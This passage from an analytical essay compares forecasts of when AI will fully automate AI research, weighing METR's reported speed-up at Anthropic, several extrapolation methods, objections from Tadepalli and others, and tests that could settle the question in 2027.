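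The method also treats METR's estimate as if it were a measurement. Suppose the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up was 4% beforehand, and METR's findings are five times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The chance then rises to 17%, and it would reach 50% only if the findings were 24 times as likely. Someone who already doubted the model should start above 4%, but then has less reason to trust the dates from its remaining runs.

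Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler forecasts of SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November's speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
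| Staff's own estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

They also used a small model by Davidson, which gives a date in 2027 if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. The research-taste line gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The uplift-per-point method gives December if the staff's estimates are accurate, and July if all the speed-up came in the past year.

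The simple methods give dates 5 to 16 months later than the filtered model, partly because most of them include no further speedup from automation and partly because the filtered model starts with a higher value for research taste. The forecasters' own conclusion is closer to the simple methods, since all of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the same data on Anthropic's research tasks and also got nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

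So the new evidence can move the date to 2027 without a detailed model. But these methods confirm one another less than they seem to. The research-taste line is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the filtered runs helped set its parameters. Several others depend on data or opinions from Anthropic's staff. The staff's estimates of uplift may well be too high, yet they produce the latest date in the table.

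### What if the acceleration compounds?

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress is harder than it sounds. She estimates that if training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. With computing power growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving sixfold, the figure would be about 2.7.

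Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that research progress depends equally on labour and experiments:

research progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

With the same experimental compute, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. At that faster pace, new ideas also become harder to find sooner, so the required increase in labour, or uplift, keeps growing. She suggests the required uplift may now be about 10, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 12.

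If faster research produces better AI and better AI makes research faster again, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles each time AI advances by what used to be a year's progress. The next advance takes six months, the one after takes three, and infinitely many take

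6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

If each advance raises the pace by only 20%, the total is 36 months. If the pace stays constant, each advance takes another six months and there is no explosion. One year of faster progress isn't enough to show which of these assumptions is right. The estimate is as sensitive to the guess about how much each advance raises the pace as the earlier time-horizon forecasts were to how much faster each doubling would be.

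In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he previously did. He has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating, and still considers this uncertain. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research, and that research must produce better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, though such a shortage could still slow progress later.

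Davidson also gives a reason to expect faster progress even if AI did not cause the acceleration. If researchers did not get much more help from AI, the same amount of research must be producing more progress than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning works so well.

### Objections to the new dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but then became more doubtful. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold, even without additional help from AI. If experimental compute did double in this way, other causes would need to explain only a 1.53-fold speed-up instead of a 1.9-fold one.

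Anthropic would have had good reason to provide the extra computing power, because experiments become more valuable when researchers can do more with them. In that case AI is still an indirect cause of the extra progress. But the company can't keep doubling its experimental compute as easily as it can copy software, so this part of the acceleration may not last. Davidson, by contrast, writes that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in computing power has not. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether this is correct.

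Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible. By his calculation, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its leading AI models. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from these answers that the newer AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

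This survey is stronger evidence than an informal poll because respondents said what they would give up instead of guessing a multiple. But the comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out any help that model already gave, and Anthropic's researchers may get more from AI than OpenAI's do. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift was slightly higher than the survey implies.

He also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Its newest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI help were the main driver of progress, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. However, Anthropic and OpenAI may still have better unreleased models.

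The Mythos jump could have had other causes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than the trend, or that its internal scores may be inflated because it optimises for its own benchmarks. If extra compute caused the jump, progress could slow again. METR's later work counts against the training-compute explanation, but not against inflated scores. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. If so, part of the gain happened only once, but progress is still much faster than before.

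Even if SAR arrives in 2027, wider superintelligence need not follow quickly. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long delay usually think that AI will need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly, and METR's report doesn't contradict them. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering behind large computing systems within a few years. He expects this to make experiments easier but not to make the resulting models very different in kind. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, was already sceptical of self-improving AI before METR reported.

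Many others have moved their dates earlier. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes similar changes by several other forecasters. They were all responding partly to the same redacted report, so averaging their new forecasts would not remove an error in that report.

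### What would separate the forecasts in 2027

AECI scores provide the earliest test. Between October 2026 and October 2027, they should rise by about 15 points if Anthropic returns to its old pace, about 29 if it keeps the new one, and much more if the acceleration compounds. By April 2027, the first two forecasts will be about seven points apart. Epoch AI would need to run its own tests to rule out inflated internal scores. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

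Anthropic could also ask its researchers the question that OpenAI asked. Even a crude survey would help distinguish the two estimates of uplift, because a sevenfold uplift implies that researchers would give up almost all their colleagues, compared with about 40% for a 1.3-fold uplift. If the company published its experimental compute, outsiders could check whether progress had sped up more than the extra experiments would explain.

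The filtered model also implies that AI's research taste has already matched a median researcher's, which people could test soon. If it has, experienced researchers who don't know which proposals came from AI should rate AI's proposals about as highly as an ordinary colleague's. If they rate AI's proposals much lower, the runs behind the February date are probably wrong, even if METR's speed-up is real.

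If development continues at full speed and 2027 ends without a SAR, the filtered model's median will have been at least ten months too early, while the mid-2028 extrapolation could still be right. If a SAR does arrive, the next thing to watch is how soon AI overtakes experts in fields where it can't generate its own data.
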